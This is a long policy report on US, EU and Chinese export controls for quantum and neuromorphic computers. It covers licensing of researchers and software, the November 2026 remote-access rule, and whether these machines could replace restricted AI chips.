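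The reporting duty was still in force in June 2026. eCFR's *Reporting on quantum deemed exports and deemed reexports* requires a report by 1 February each year, with the same personal information as a licence application. When a researcher leaves, the university or company must notify the Bureau within 30 days and say, if it knows, whether the researcher is going to a job in one of the countries of concern.

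This arrangement mostly postpones the decision. The Bureau can still require a licence for a particular researcher, and it asked the public what would happen if it withdrew the general licence. *US Puts Export Controls on Quantum Computers* (Zhang, 2024) quotes Kevin Wolf, a former senior official at the Bureau, as saying that it was keeping the status quo and gathering information, "almost certainly" to decide later whether to change it. A Chinese physicist choosing where to start a five-year project would have to consider that the rules might change.

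### What the controls are for

The Bureau of Industry and Security explains the individual quantum entries purely in terms of engineering and mentions neither encryption nor AI. But officials were evidently willing to name AI where it was a reason for a control. In the same rule, which also covers semiconductors, the Bureau gives "faster and more robust artificial intelligence" as one reason for controlling the know-how to make gate-all-around transistors. It also deleted the old entry for neural network integrated circuits because 3A090 now covers chips for machine learning.

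SIPRI's *Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies* (2025) gives a fuller account of the military reasons, covering deterrence, military command and "Q-day", the day when a quantum computer can break the encryption in common use. It calls the idea that quantum technology will expose submarines and stealth aircraft a "recurring narrative". That idea depends on quantum sensors, which measure magnetic fields, gravity or light very precisely and don't need a quantum computer. Limits on qubit counts therefore don't restrict these sensors, although sensors and quantum computers can use some of the same materials and cooling equipment.

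CMS notes that the EU's economic security strategy treats AI, quantum technology and semiconductors as critical technologies. This grouping does not mean that the EU controls quantum computers because of what they could do for AI.

The fear that encryption will be broken remains strong. In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14413 called for keeping quantum-enabling technologies from adversaries. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Unreleased AI models found the weaknesses through mathematics, without a quantum computer, so export controls on quantum hardware could not have prevented the discovery.

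### Named buyers and investors

In addition to controlling particular equipment, the United States restricts exports to organisations on its Entity List. American exporters need a licence to send these organisations many ordinary goods, including laboratory instruments that fall below every technical limit. In November 2021 the Commerce Department added eight Chinese organisations, including QuantumCTek, which makes equipment for quantum communication and computing. In May 2024 it added a larger group that included the University of Science and Technology of China and Origin Quantum, which developed the Wukong computer.

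The listing did not stop the university from presenting Zuchongzhi 3.0, which has as many qubits as Willow and nearly the same error rate. This is weak evidence of the list's long-term effect, because the team may have bought its foreign equipment before May 2024.

A third measure, from the US Treasury, bans American investors from putting money into Chinese companies that develop quantum computers or make critical parts for them, such as the refrigerators. The regulation's definition, US Treasury's *Quantum computer* (2024), covers any computer that uses "the collective properties of quantum states". It sets no minimum number of qubits and no error limit, so it includes annealers and small research machines that anyone may export. American investors can't buy a share in a Chinese start-up with a ten-qubit prototype, for example, even though the start-up has nothing on the export list.

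The regulation's stated authority is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows a president to restrict transactions during a declared national emergency. A programme based on that act lasts only as long as presidents keep renewing the emergency. In December 2025 Congress gave the programme a firmer legal basis by passing the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act as part of the annual defence bill. The new act covers quantum technology and directs the Treasury to write new regulations.

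### Effects so far

The clearest complaints come from small companies. Carl Williams, a consultant and former government scientist, told Zhang that the rule was better than it might have been but still "a heavy lift" for them. Williams said that about half of the technical workforce in the American quantum industry is foreign and that the largest group is Chinese. A start-up that wants to keep hiring from that group needs an export lawyer, whom large firms already employ. Kate Timmerman, head of the Chicago Quantum Exchange, was more positive and thought the Bureau had deliberately avoided hindering research.

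The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the burden would be small. It expected about 800 extra submissions from the whole rule, including its semiconductor entries. It allows about half an hour for a licence application and an hour and a half for a submission under an exception, so the total would be at most 1,200 hours. This estimate covers only the time spent on forms, whereas Williams was describing the burden of working out which forms a company needs.

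European companies complain about licensing delays. In October 2026 the European Quantum Industry Consortium (QuIC), a trade association, asked the EU to speed up licensing and to add South Korea to EU001, a general authorisation that lets exporters send most listed items to a few close partners without individual licences. Ivezic (2026) points out in *Quantum Export Controls* that QuIC's paper contains no data on how long licences take. Slow licensing may well be a serious problem for companies that sell a handful of expensive machines a year, but QuIC has not shown how common the delays are or whether companies have lost sales because of them. The request to add South Korea is easier to judge because it depends on whether the EU trusts South Korea's own export controls.

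For China, the controls have had the best chance of working on refrigerators, because only a few firms make the most powerful ones in quantity, led by Bluefors in Finland and Oxford Instruments in Britain. Even so, The Quantum Insider describes a case in which Britain refused Oxford Instruments a licence and the Beijing Academy of Quantum Information Sciences reportedly bought from Bluefors instead, before Finland's controls were fully in place. The EU's common control list makes a repeat less likely.

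China has also begun to make its own dilution refrigerators, which cool superconducting qubits. Within two years of the first controls, QuantumCTek and the Anhui Quantum Computing Engineering Research Centre, which Origin Quantum helped to found, had started factory production. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, argues in *Export Controls Accelerate China's Quantum Supply Chain* that the controls sped this up because Chinese laboratories that had preferred proven foreign equipment now had to work with local suppliers and help them improve their equipment. RUSI sees the same change in microwave interconnects, the components that carry signals to and from the qubits.

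The controls are probably only partly responsible for China's production of these refrigerators. By RUSI's own account, Chinese government support and signs of coming American restrictions had laid the groundwork since as early as 2018. The Chinese refrigerators, though now made in factories, may also not match the best European ones in cooling power or reliability. If they don't, the controls are still slowing down the builders of the largest quantum computers, even while helping a future competitor to grow.

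Materials are harder to control than refrigerators. Russia and China can produce some silicon-28 themselves. Helium-3, a rare gas that dilution refrigerators need, and the synthetic diamond used in some quantum sensors still fall mainly under older rules with uneven coverage. Lasers and much of the control electronics have too many suppliers for a ban to work, so the IISS analysts expect controls to raise China's costs and cause delays without cutting off supply. China also restricts exports, including cooling technology for temperatures below 6 kelvin.

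IISS analysts Dongyoun Cho and Maria Shagina call the Western policy "anticipatory containment", because governments have restricted almost every layer of the industry before it has a mature product to sell. They warn that the policy could weaken the companies it depends on. Bluefors gives Finland influence over other countries' quantum programmes only as long as it stays in business and ahead of its rivals, and each lost Chinese order leaves it with less money for research. Governments have started to make up for the lost revenue with subsidies and investments. In May 2026 the Trump administration signed letters of intent to put $2 billion into minority stakes in nine quantum companies. RUSI expects Chinese suppliers to start selling equipment in Europe, where they would compete with the firms that the controls have cut off from China.

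## Controls on software, technical knowledge and remote access

A Chinese laboratory that can't import an advanced quantum computer can still download the software for programming one, and may be able to rent time on a machine in the United States. Export rules treat software, technical knowledge and remote use separately from the machines. For quantum and neuromorphic computers, the rules mainly restrict what would help someone build the hardware.

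### Software and know-how on the control list

Software and "technology" have their own ECCNs, marked D and E. Technology means the information needed to develop, make or use something, such as blueprints and manufacturing recipes. An exporter may therefore need one licence for a machine and another for a file that explains how to make it. Emailing the file abroad counts as an export.

For quantum computers, ECCN 4D906 covers software "specially designed" or modified for developing or producing the devices that hold the qubits or the components that control and measure them. ECCN 4E906 covers the know-how for developing or making the same parts, and for using the controlled design software. Both entries apply only if the parts are for a computer above the limits in 4A906. For example, 4D906 would cover a layout program written specially for the chips of a 2,000-qubit machine, but not one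 written specially for a chip with Willow's 105 qubits and error rate.

Neither entry covers software for running a quantum computer, so a company needs no licence under either to export a quantum machine learning algorithm or a compiler, which translates a program into gates.

The equivalent entry for neural computers, 4D001, also covers only software for developing or producing the machines. The related entry for know-how, 4E001, goes further and includes their "use":

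| Computer | Software for designing or making it | Know-how for designing or making it | Know-how for using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural computer (4A004) | 4D001 | 4E001 | 4E001 |
| Computer with advanced AI chips (4A090) | 4D090 | 4E001 | Not covered |
| Quantum computer (4A906) | 4D906, for the parts above | 4E906, for the parts above | Not covered |

The difference has limited practical effect because US export regulations define "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, and the Bureau of Industry and Security counts technology as "use" technology only if it covers all six. A tutorial on programming Loihi 2 covers only operation, so 4E001 does not apply to it. A full set of service manuals might meet the definition.

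Software for designing a computer can need an export licence even when the computer itself does not. An American company can ship a neural computer to Germany without a licence, but the eCFR lists the software for designing one under "NS Column 1", a stricter category that applies to every country except Canada. An exception removes the licence requirement for most friendly countries, but not for China, if the recipient promises in writing not to pass the software on to certain other countries. Quantum software has no such exception, so exporters need a licence for every country that has not adopted equivalent controls.

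The general licence for foreign researchers, described in the previous section, covers both quantum entries. eCFR's *§ 743.8 Reporting on quantum deemed exports and deemed reexports* also requires employers to report sharing know-how for cryogenic refrigerators and purified silicon.

### What publication releases from control

These entries do not apply to published material. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software and technology fall outside the export regulations once they are available to the public "without restrictions" on further dissemination. Release through libraries, open conferences or public websites counts. SLAC's *Publicly Available*, guidance from an American physics laboratory, adds that submitting a manuscript or an algorithm for publication can be enough. The Bureau of Industry and Security also excludes the results of fundamental research, university course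 teaching and the contents of published patents.

The exclusion covers most of the software that researchers use to program quantum computers. Qiskit from IBM, PennyLane from the Canadian company Xanadu and CUDA-Q from NVIDIA are open-source toolkits for writing quantum circuits, simulating them on ordinary processors or GPUs, and running them on quantum processors. PennyLane was designed for trainable circuits. Intel's Lava is an open-source toolkit for spiking networks. Algorithms such as HHL and EventProp appear in published papers, so anyone may use them too.

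Most of this software would need no licence even without the exclusion, because it helps people use the machines rather than build them. Qiskit Metal, which IBM released in 2021, is different because it is a tool for designing superconducting quantum chips, the kind of work 4D906 concerns. IBM published the source code, so a foreign laboratory may download the tool regardless of what chip it plans to design.

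If a company gives a program away but forbids users to pass it on, the program does not count as published and the export regulations still apply. Whether an exporter needs a licence then depends on the control list and the recipient. When Intel released Lava in 2021, it gave the component that connects to Loihi chips only to members of its research network. That component runs programs on the chips and does not help anyone design chips, so control list entry 4D001 probably does not cover it.

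The US government can still control certain encryption software and files for producing firearms after publication, which are the two exceptions listed in CustomsMobile's *§ 734.7*, an online copy of the rule. A printed book of encryption source code is outside the regulations, but the same code in electronic form can fall under them. The rule has no such exception for published AI, quantum or neuromorphic software.

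### The American rule on remote access

Until November 2026, the United States did not treat renting out computing power as an export. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau took this position in a 2009 opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could therefore use one in a data centre abroad. The January 2026 licensing policy for China partly addressed this by requiring recipients of licensed chips to screen their customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

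The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. The rule requires a licence to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a country, when someone involved knows they will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to certain companies. It still does not treat renting computing power as an export.

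"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The companies in question are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent company headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese.

The rule also applies when a data centre changes its customers. Suppose an operator in Norway has 2,000 H100s and serves only European companies. If it later signs a contract to supply a Chinese company with 1,000 of them, which have a combined TPP of 15.8 million, it needs a licence even though the chips are already installed. It would still need one if it divided the chips between two sites that share work as a single system, because the limit applies to "linked data centers" together, as Morrison Foerster explains. The operator also cannot rely on the usual allowance for foreign products that contain only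 a small share of American parts.

Data centres that supplied this much computing power before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". The Bureau will decide applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, because it does not consider them the same security threat.

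Chip exporters, foundries and data centres must also investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. This may be the hardest requirement to meet. A data centre can measure how many chips a customer uses, but a chain of holding companies can hide the customer's ultimate parent.

The separate licence requirement covers shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might pass them on. It applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are, subject to the exception for American-owned companies mentioned earlier. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting other officials. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or stricter chip licensing.

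### The end of the control on model weights

The November rule also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including ECCN 4E091, a worldwide control on the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

The deleted entry defined training compute more carefully than most other rules. It used the rule of six operations per weight for each training example, and applied it "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". A developer would have counted the operations the training method required, whatever chip performed them. That would have removed some of the uncertainty about neuromorphic chips, but officials would still have had to decide which operations a spiking network requires.

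The entry also covered training on synthetic data. If more than 10% of the operations involved unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were unpublished, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. A company could not have stayed under the limit simply by training a large model in private and using its outputs to train a smaller one.

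The control exempted published weights and the weights of any model that took less computation to train than it would take to match the best published model. It would therefore have covered fewer models as open ones improved. It would have protected only closed models' lead over open ones, since a buyer could download an open model to match anything less capable.

### Whether the rule covers quantum and neuromorphic clouds

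Companies already offer quantum computing over the internet, and European research groups give outside users remote access to SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS. The November rule does not cover services that use only quantum processors. Morrison Foerster lists the covered hardware as advanced AI chips (3A090, except high-bandwidth memory), computers that contain them (4A090), and related items that meet the same performance limits. The list does not include quantum computers (4A906).

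A provider that links a quantum processor to a large bank of GPUs could still come under the rule because of the GPUs. The quantum processor would add nothing to the total, since its gates have no TPP.

A cloud service that runs on neuromorphic chips would be covered only if the chips reached the cut-offs for advanced AI chips. The control list has a paragraph, 4A004.z, for neural computers that reach these cut-offs, and the reference to related items presumably includes it. Loihi 2 falls far short of the cut-offs, and NorthPole also appears to fall outside them.

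This creates a gap, at least on paper. A hundred NorthPole racks would hold 28,800 cards with a combined TPP of about 46 million, almost four times the limit for remote access. But the rule applies to shipments of listed chips, and NorthPole probably isn't listed, so an operator could rent all hundred racks to a Chinese company without a licence under this rule. The customer could run models on them but not train a frontier model, because NorthPole is an inference chip.

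### A quantum machine learning project, step by step

A university team in China that wants to test a 34-qubit circuit for classifying images can start by downloading the PennyLane toolkit, which needs no licence because it is published. Even the University of Science and Technology of China, which is on the US Entity List, could download it, because the list restricts only items that fall under the export regulations.

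The team then simulates the circuit on GPUs. The state of 34 qubits takes 275 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of four H100s with 80 gigabytes each. An American company would need a licence to ship those chips to China, but the team can rent them from a data centre in Japan. Their combined TPP is about 63,000, or half a percent of the limit for remote access, so the project alone does not trigger the rule. But if the limit applies to all of the data centre's Chinese customers together, even a small project could push a busy data centre over it.

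The team could run much larger simulations before reaching the limit. About 760 H100s together have 61,000 gigabytes of memory, enough to store the state of 41 qubits. A 42-qubit state would need 70,000 gigabytes, although the team could make it fit by storing each number less precisely.

Finally, the team rents time on a quantum processor in the United States. It sends its circuit over the internet and receives the measurement results, while the machine stays where it is. This step needs no licence either, on the Bureau's long-standing view that supplying computing power is not an export. The same reasoning should apply even to a computer above the limits in 4A906.

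So none of the three steps requires the team or its suppliers to get an export licence. US sanctions, or restrictions on military and intelligence work, could still prevent a provider from serving a particular customer, and the provider can always refuse. If the provider's engineers sent the team unpublished instructions for making the processor's qubits, and the processor were above the 4A906 limits, those instructions would fall under 4E906, and the Bureau would normally refuse a licence for China.

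### China's draft controls

China has started to control exports of its own AI technology. On 16 October 2026, in Announcement No. 48, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biotechnology. The AI technologies cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

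Until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer any listed technology. This also applies to transfers they had already begun. A company must register if it sells a technology abroad, licenses it for use there, or comes under foreign ownership or control. It must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. Registration is less demanding than licensing, but it gives the government a record of who is sending what before the permanent rules begin.

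Like the United States, China exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The weights of the 7-billion-parameter SpikingBrain model should qualify, because its developers have released them. A company that wants to sell an unpublished model abroad must check whether China's export control list covers it.

The cases named for registration do not include remote use of a Chinese model by foreign customers when the weights stay on the developer's own computers, but the ministry can add cases. American export rules no longer control model weights, but they restrict the supply of chips for large-scale remote use.

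The announcement's description of the AI group mentions neither quantum nor brain-inspired computing. However, the heading "computing clusters" is broad enough that the makers of a large neuromorphic machine such as Darwin Monkey would need to check the annex, which defines the individual technologies.

### Can software controls work?

A control on software is useful only while the software is hard to get. Officials could add quantum machine learning toolkits to the control list and remove the exemption for published versions, but copies are already on computers worldwide. Chinese users also have domestic alternatives, including QPanda from Origin Quantum and MindSpore Quantum from Huawei. The control would therefore do little more than inconvenience Chinese teams, and it would deprive American developers of foreign contributors and customers.

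The First Amendment would also make it harder for the US government to restrict the publication of source code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code as a form of expression. The ruling does not forbid every control on code, but the government would have to justify a ban on publishing it. It would be difficult to justify a ban on toolkits that have not yet helped anyone train a competitive language model.

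Controls on unpublished manufacturing knowledge are more likely to work. A paper may describe a new qubit and its error rate without including every cleaning step, material supplier and failed attempt that a factory would need to know about. Companies already keep such details from their competitors, and 4E906 backs that secrecy with legal penalties. But the owner of unclassified know-how can generally free it from control by publishing it, without government permission.

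Remote access is easier to control than software because the provider keeps the machine and can identify its customers, record what they run and disconnect them. None of this is possible once someone has downloaded a toolkit. Far fewer companies also provide advanced quantum computers than GPUs, so officials would have fewer to supervise.

However, restricting access to quantum clouds would currently do very little to limit AI development. The language-model experiments described earlier used circuits that researchers could simulate on conventional hardware, so a team that lost access to the quantum processor could have continued without it.

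## Whether these machines could replace restricted AI chips

People who want AI rules for neuromorphic and quantum computers often predict that a country that can't buy enough GPUs will build something else. In practice they mean China. The prediction depends on five claims, and it fails if any of them is false:

1. US controls leave Chinese developers short of conventional AI chips.
2. The developers respond by moving to a different kind of computer.
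3. Chinese factories can make that computer without restricted foreign technology.
4. It can train models that compete with those trained on GPUs.
5. China can build enough of these computers before the controls stop mattering.

### How short of chips China is

The shortage is real, but its size depends on the measure used. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce about 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This estimate assumes that Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, which the paper considers very generous.

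Epoch AI expects even less, because Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that sit beside a processor and feed it data. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply that year, its output would still be only about 11% of NVIDIA's. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company makes HBM in volume yet, although Huawei ships some without naming a source.

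Chinese developers have more computing power than Huawei can supply, because they also buy, smuggle and rent foreign chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a study from December 2026, includes these sources. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms:

| US policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent chips through large American cloud companies | 7 times | 3 to 5 times |
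| Enforce the controls strictly and withdraw licences for NVIDIA's H200 | 12 times | 5 to 17 times |

The ranges for 2030 depend on how quickly China expands its own chip production. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies. The United States both loosened and tightened its controls in 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased licensing for chips like the H200 in January, and the November rule restricted remote access.

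Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the lack of computing power at Chinese AI labs to limited capital as well as export controls, so some of the shortage would remain if the controls ended.

### Where Chinese developers have turned

So far, Chinese developers have mostly replaced NVIDIA's chips with other conventional ones. According to *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), Huawei has orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and its AI chip revenue was $7.5 billion in 2025. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, Deng (2026) expects Huawei and its Chinese rival Cambricon to dominate the country's AI servers.

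In *China's chip push gains momentum*, published by the state-run Global Times, Ma (2026) reports that Huawei's next Ascend chip should be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, and that annual upgrades will follow through 2029. In *China's AI chips hit three walls*, Li (2026) describes a wider race to improve memory, packaging and the connections between chips. These improvements get data to conventional arithmetic circuits faster but don't replace those circuits.

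Developers prefer conventional chips because they are easier to switch to. A developer who switches from NVIDIA to Huawei must rewrite low-level software but can keep the model, the data and the training method. Spiking hardware would also require a new training method, and nobody has a quantum training method to switch to. Even the SpikingBrain team trained its models on GPUs.

A long shortage could still make unusual designs more attractive. Ma notes that computing-in-memory, in which memory cells do some of the arithmetic, was a main topic at a Beijing conference on AI computing in September 2026.

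### Making the machines in China

A chip like the H100 needs very fine circuits, HBM, and packaging that joins the two. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* describes China's access to all three as "severely constrained". Neuromorphic chips avoid some of these bottlenecks. *Darwin3* (2023), which describes the chip used in Darwin Monkey, lists the manufacturing processes of several designs. The table adds NorthPole and the H100 for comparison, and smaller process numbers mean finer circuits:

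| Chip | Process (nanometres) | Area (square millimetres) | Where the weights are |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 4 | 814 | HBM |
| Loihi 2 | about 7 | 31 | On the chip |
| NorthPole | 12 | 800 | On the chip |
| Darwin3 | 22 | 359 | On the chip |
| TrueNorth, an older IBM chip | 28 | 430 | On the chip |

None of the four neuromorphic chips needs HBM. Chinese factories can make circuits of 22 or 28 nanometres in volume, since American controls on chipmaking equipment mainly concern logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or finer. Loihi 2 would be much harder to copy because Intel makes it with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which ASML is not allowed to sell to China. A Chinese equivalent would need the 7-nanometre production lines of SMIC, the country's leading foundry. Fifteen Chinese chip companies already compete for that capacity, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers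 chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026).

Darwin3's designers laid out the chip for a manufacturing process owned by GlobalFoundries, an American company. Zhejiang University's *World's first 2-billion-neuron brain-inspired computer unveiled by ZJU* (2025) credits Darwin Monkey to "domestic wafer manufacturing", which could mean either the chips or the silicon base that connects them. To make the chips in a Chinese factory, the designers would have to adapt the layout to that factory's process, which is expensive but feasible.

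The base may be the harder part to make. *DarwinWafer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the designers mounted 64 chips on one silicon disc 300 millimetres across. A lithography machine prints only a small field at a time, so they had to join many fields without breaking the wires that cross the edges. They also had to etch deep holes through the disc to carry power and signals from the back. Heat bent the assembled disc too much to bond it reliably to a circuit board, so they clamped it against spring-loaded pins instead.

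Zhejiang University calls this packaging CoWoS-S, the name of a TSMC technology that also connects GPUs to their HBM. Large neuromorphic machines therefore avoid the memory bottleneck but still face the packaging bottleneck. They also depend on foreign design software. Zhu and colleagues mention tools from the American companies Cadence, Synopsys and Keysight.

Some Chinese laboratories use even older processes. Guangming Daily's *首款神经动力学芯片问世 有助于脑机接口等技术发展* (2026) describes a 40-nanometre chip from Peking University and the Shanghai Institute of Microsystem and Information Technology. The electrical conductance of its memory cells drifts predictably after data is written to them, and the designers use this drift to do part of the calculation. The chip reconstructed the folded surface of a brain up to 478 times as fast as an advanced GPU. But its computing array covers only 0.28 square millimetres,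 and the task suits the drift unusually well, so the speedup is poor evidence of how the chip would perform on language models.

Superconducting quantum chips don't need very fine circuits either, and China already makes the processors and some of the refrigerators. The difficulty is the number of chips needed. Hoefler and colleagues studied a 19-million-qubit machine that would still be far slower at arithmetic than a single GPU. Matching it would take about 180,000 chips like Zuchongzhi 3.0's, all working together.

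### Whether a wafer of spiking chips could replace a GPU

Nobody has trained a competitive language model on a neuromorphic or quantum computer. Zhejiang University says Darwin Monkey runs a "DeepSeek brain-inspired large model", but running a model is much easier than training one. Zhu and colleagues list richer on-chip learning as future work and say the hardware still needs mature software.

If someone solved the training problem, though, these machines might match an H100 on some work. Zhu and colleagues measured an average energy use of 4.9 trillionths of a joule for each spike delivered over a connection. At that rate, a disc of 64 chips drawing 100 watts delivers about 20 trillion spikes a second, roughly a third of its peak. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs 200 trillion multiply-accumulate steps a second. If 90% of the units in the spiking network were silent at any moment, the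 disc's 20 trillion spikes would do the same work as those 200 trillion steps.

One disc would then match one H100, using a seventh of the power but 28 times as much chip area, plus the disc itself. The frontier run in the earlier example would need about 29,000 discs, and Darwin Monkey has 15. This estimate also depends on the discs exchanging data fast enough and on a spiking network learning as much from each operation as a conventional one does.

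### China's programmes and their budgets

China has promoted brain-inspired AI at a national level for a decade. In 2016 the government approved the China Brain Project, a 15-year programme, and its 2017 AI plan uses the Chinese term for "brain-inspired" or "neuromorphic" about 20 times. Neuromorphic chips are only one part of this effort. *China AI Brain Research*, a paper from the US-based Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides it into three fields: AI modelled on human thought, maps of the brain's wiring, and interfaces between brains and computers.

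The fullest argument for taking the programme seriously comes from Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*. They collect statements from leading Chinese scientists who doubt that language models alone will lead to general AI:

| Institution | Work | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | SpikingBrain, and a platform of spiking networks led by Zeng Yi | AI that copies the structure and mechanisms of the brain |
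| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Brain emulation, alongside large models | General AI by more than one route |
| Zhejiang University | Darwin chips and Darwin Monkey | Brain simulation, and a "stepping stone" to general AI |
| Peking University | The 40-nanometre memory chip | Live models of a patient's brain |

Two of the scientists, Xu Bo and Pu Muming, suggest that learning rules based on the timing of spikes could improve on or even replace backpropagation. If they are right, neuromorphic chips would become much better suited to training.

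Hannas and colleagues compare the programme with China's early support for solar panels. China now makes at least 75% of the world's supply, and they argue that a patient, state-directed strategy may again beat Western companies looking for quick returns. But solar panels already worked when China began making them cheaply, while brain-inspired training has yet to produce a competitive model.

The brief's survey of research papers is also weaker evidence for spiking hardware than it first appears. Of the 24 highlighted papers, only three have titles about spiking or brain-inspired networks. Many of the others propose ways to improve or test ordinary language models. The search required each paper to mention language models, so it would have missed much of the work on chips. The brief's central criticism, that language models have no real capacity to reason, has become harder to defend since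 January 2025, as the AI proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture shows.

Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that nobody knows exactly how much China spends on this work, although government funding plans for 2024 and 2025 include several brain-inspired approaches as well as large generative models. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge funding from a national research programme, Zhejiang province, a Sino-German exchange scheme and similar bodies, which is typical of university research.

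China's quantum programme centres on the University of Science and Technology of China and the company Origin Quantum. The Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan list quantum technology among the industries of the future. The consultancy McKinsey has estimated China's announced public funding for the field at about $15 billion, but the figure includes communication and sensors, and no published budget confirms it.

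Spending on conventional AI is much larger. Brookings reports that Alibaba alone plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, and that four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. Conventional AI chips are also far more numerous. Darwin Monkey contains 960 neuromorphic chips, while Huawei may make hundreds of thousands of AI chips, or more, each year.

### How long new chips have taken to catch on

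It took 13 years to get from general-purpose software for GPUs to a large language model trained on them. NVIDIA released CUDA, which lets programmers use its graphics chips for other calculations, in 2007. Two years later, researchers at Stanford reported that GPUs could train some neural networks up to 70 times as fast as ordinary processors. In 2012, a network called AlexNet, trained on two gaming cards in less than a week, won an image recognition contest by a wide margin, and most of the field soon switched to GPUs. NVIDIA added a software library for neural networks in 2014 and circuits specialized for matrix calculations in 2017. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on chips with those circuits in 2020.

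Google moved faster with its tensor processing unit (TPU). Engineers started work on it in 2013 and installed it in data centres in 2015, but the first version could only run models that had already been trained. A version that could train models followed in 2017. In 2022 Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters trained on 6,144 TPUs. This was nine years after work on the TPU began, even though Google wrote its own software and was its own largest customer.

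GPUs and Google's AI chip started with advantages that neuromorphic and quantum computers lack. Gamers had already paid for the mass production of GPUs, and Google could have its chip made in existing factories. Both chips also did the matrix arithmetic that neural networks already used, so researchers could keep their training methods.

By this measure, neuromorphic training is still behind where conventional training was in 2012. AlexNet, trained that year, took about 5 × 10^17 operations, around 100,000 times as many as Renner and colleagues' network on Loihi. The largest training runs grew a billionfold in the 13 years from AlexNet to Grok 4. If a neuromorphic machine matched AlexNet in 2027 and training runs on its successors grew at the same rate, they would reach 10^26 operations in about 2039. Investors might fund this growth faster, now that they know what large models are worth.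 But by 2039 frontier AI will have advanced further, and Chinese makers of conventional chips will have had 13 more years to catch up.

### Moving inference off GPUs

A developer short of GPUs could gain more by moving inference to other chips than by moving training. Suppose a company uses 15,000 GPUs for training and another 15,000 to serve customers. If chips like NorthPole took over inference, the company could use all 30,000 GPUs for training.

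Inference is the most plausible way for neuromorphic hardware to affect frontier AI in the next few years, because inference chips of this kind already exist and don't need HBM. But they need a great deal of silicon. About 64 chips of NorthPole's size fit on a wafer, so the 440 cards for one copy of a 120-billion-parameter model would take seven wafers even if every chip worked. The chips would also need a 12-nanometre process, which is fine enough for the American equipment controls to apply.

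Robots and weapons could benefit sooner from chips that use little power. The gain depends on what else the battery has to run. If a small drone uses 150 watts to hover and 15 watts for a conventional AI computer, replacing the computer with a one-watt chip would let it fly about 9% longer. A stationary sensor that listens for vehicles would gain much more. A 10-watt-hour battery would run a five-watt computer for two hours or a five-milliwatt chip for 83 days. Such sensors would be useful to armies and would put AI in more places, but they would run small networks trained elsewhere and would not make frontier models more capable.

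### Quantum simulation and AI-designed algorithms

Quantum computers could help AI indirectly by simulating molecules and materials, which Hoefler and colleagues consider their most promising use. A quantum computer would calculate properties that ordinary computers can only approximate, and a neural network on GPUs would learn from the results. In 2021, a team led by Joonho Lee estimated that simulating the metal cluster that some bacteria use to capture nitrogen would take four million physical qubits and just under four days. At that speed, one machine could add about 90 such examples a year to the training data. These might be very valuable to a chemistry model but would do nothing for a language model trained on trillions of tokens. A better material for making chips would matter more to AI, though factories would need years to adopt it.

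AI is already influencing quantum computing in turn. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results. The main one is a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices whose running time grows "quasi-polynomially", which is faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but far more slowly than an exponential. For a problem of size 1,024, an exponential method might take 2^1,024 steps and a quasi-polynomial one 2^100. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the algorithm does not break the current US standards but expects the attack to improve.

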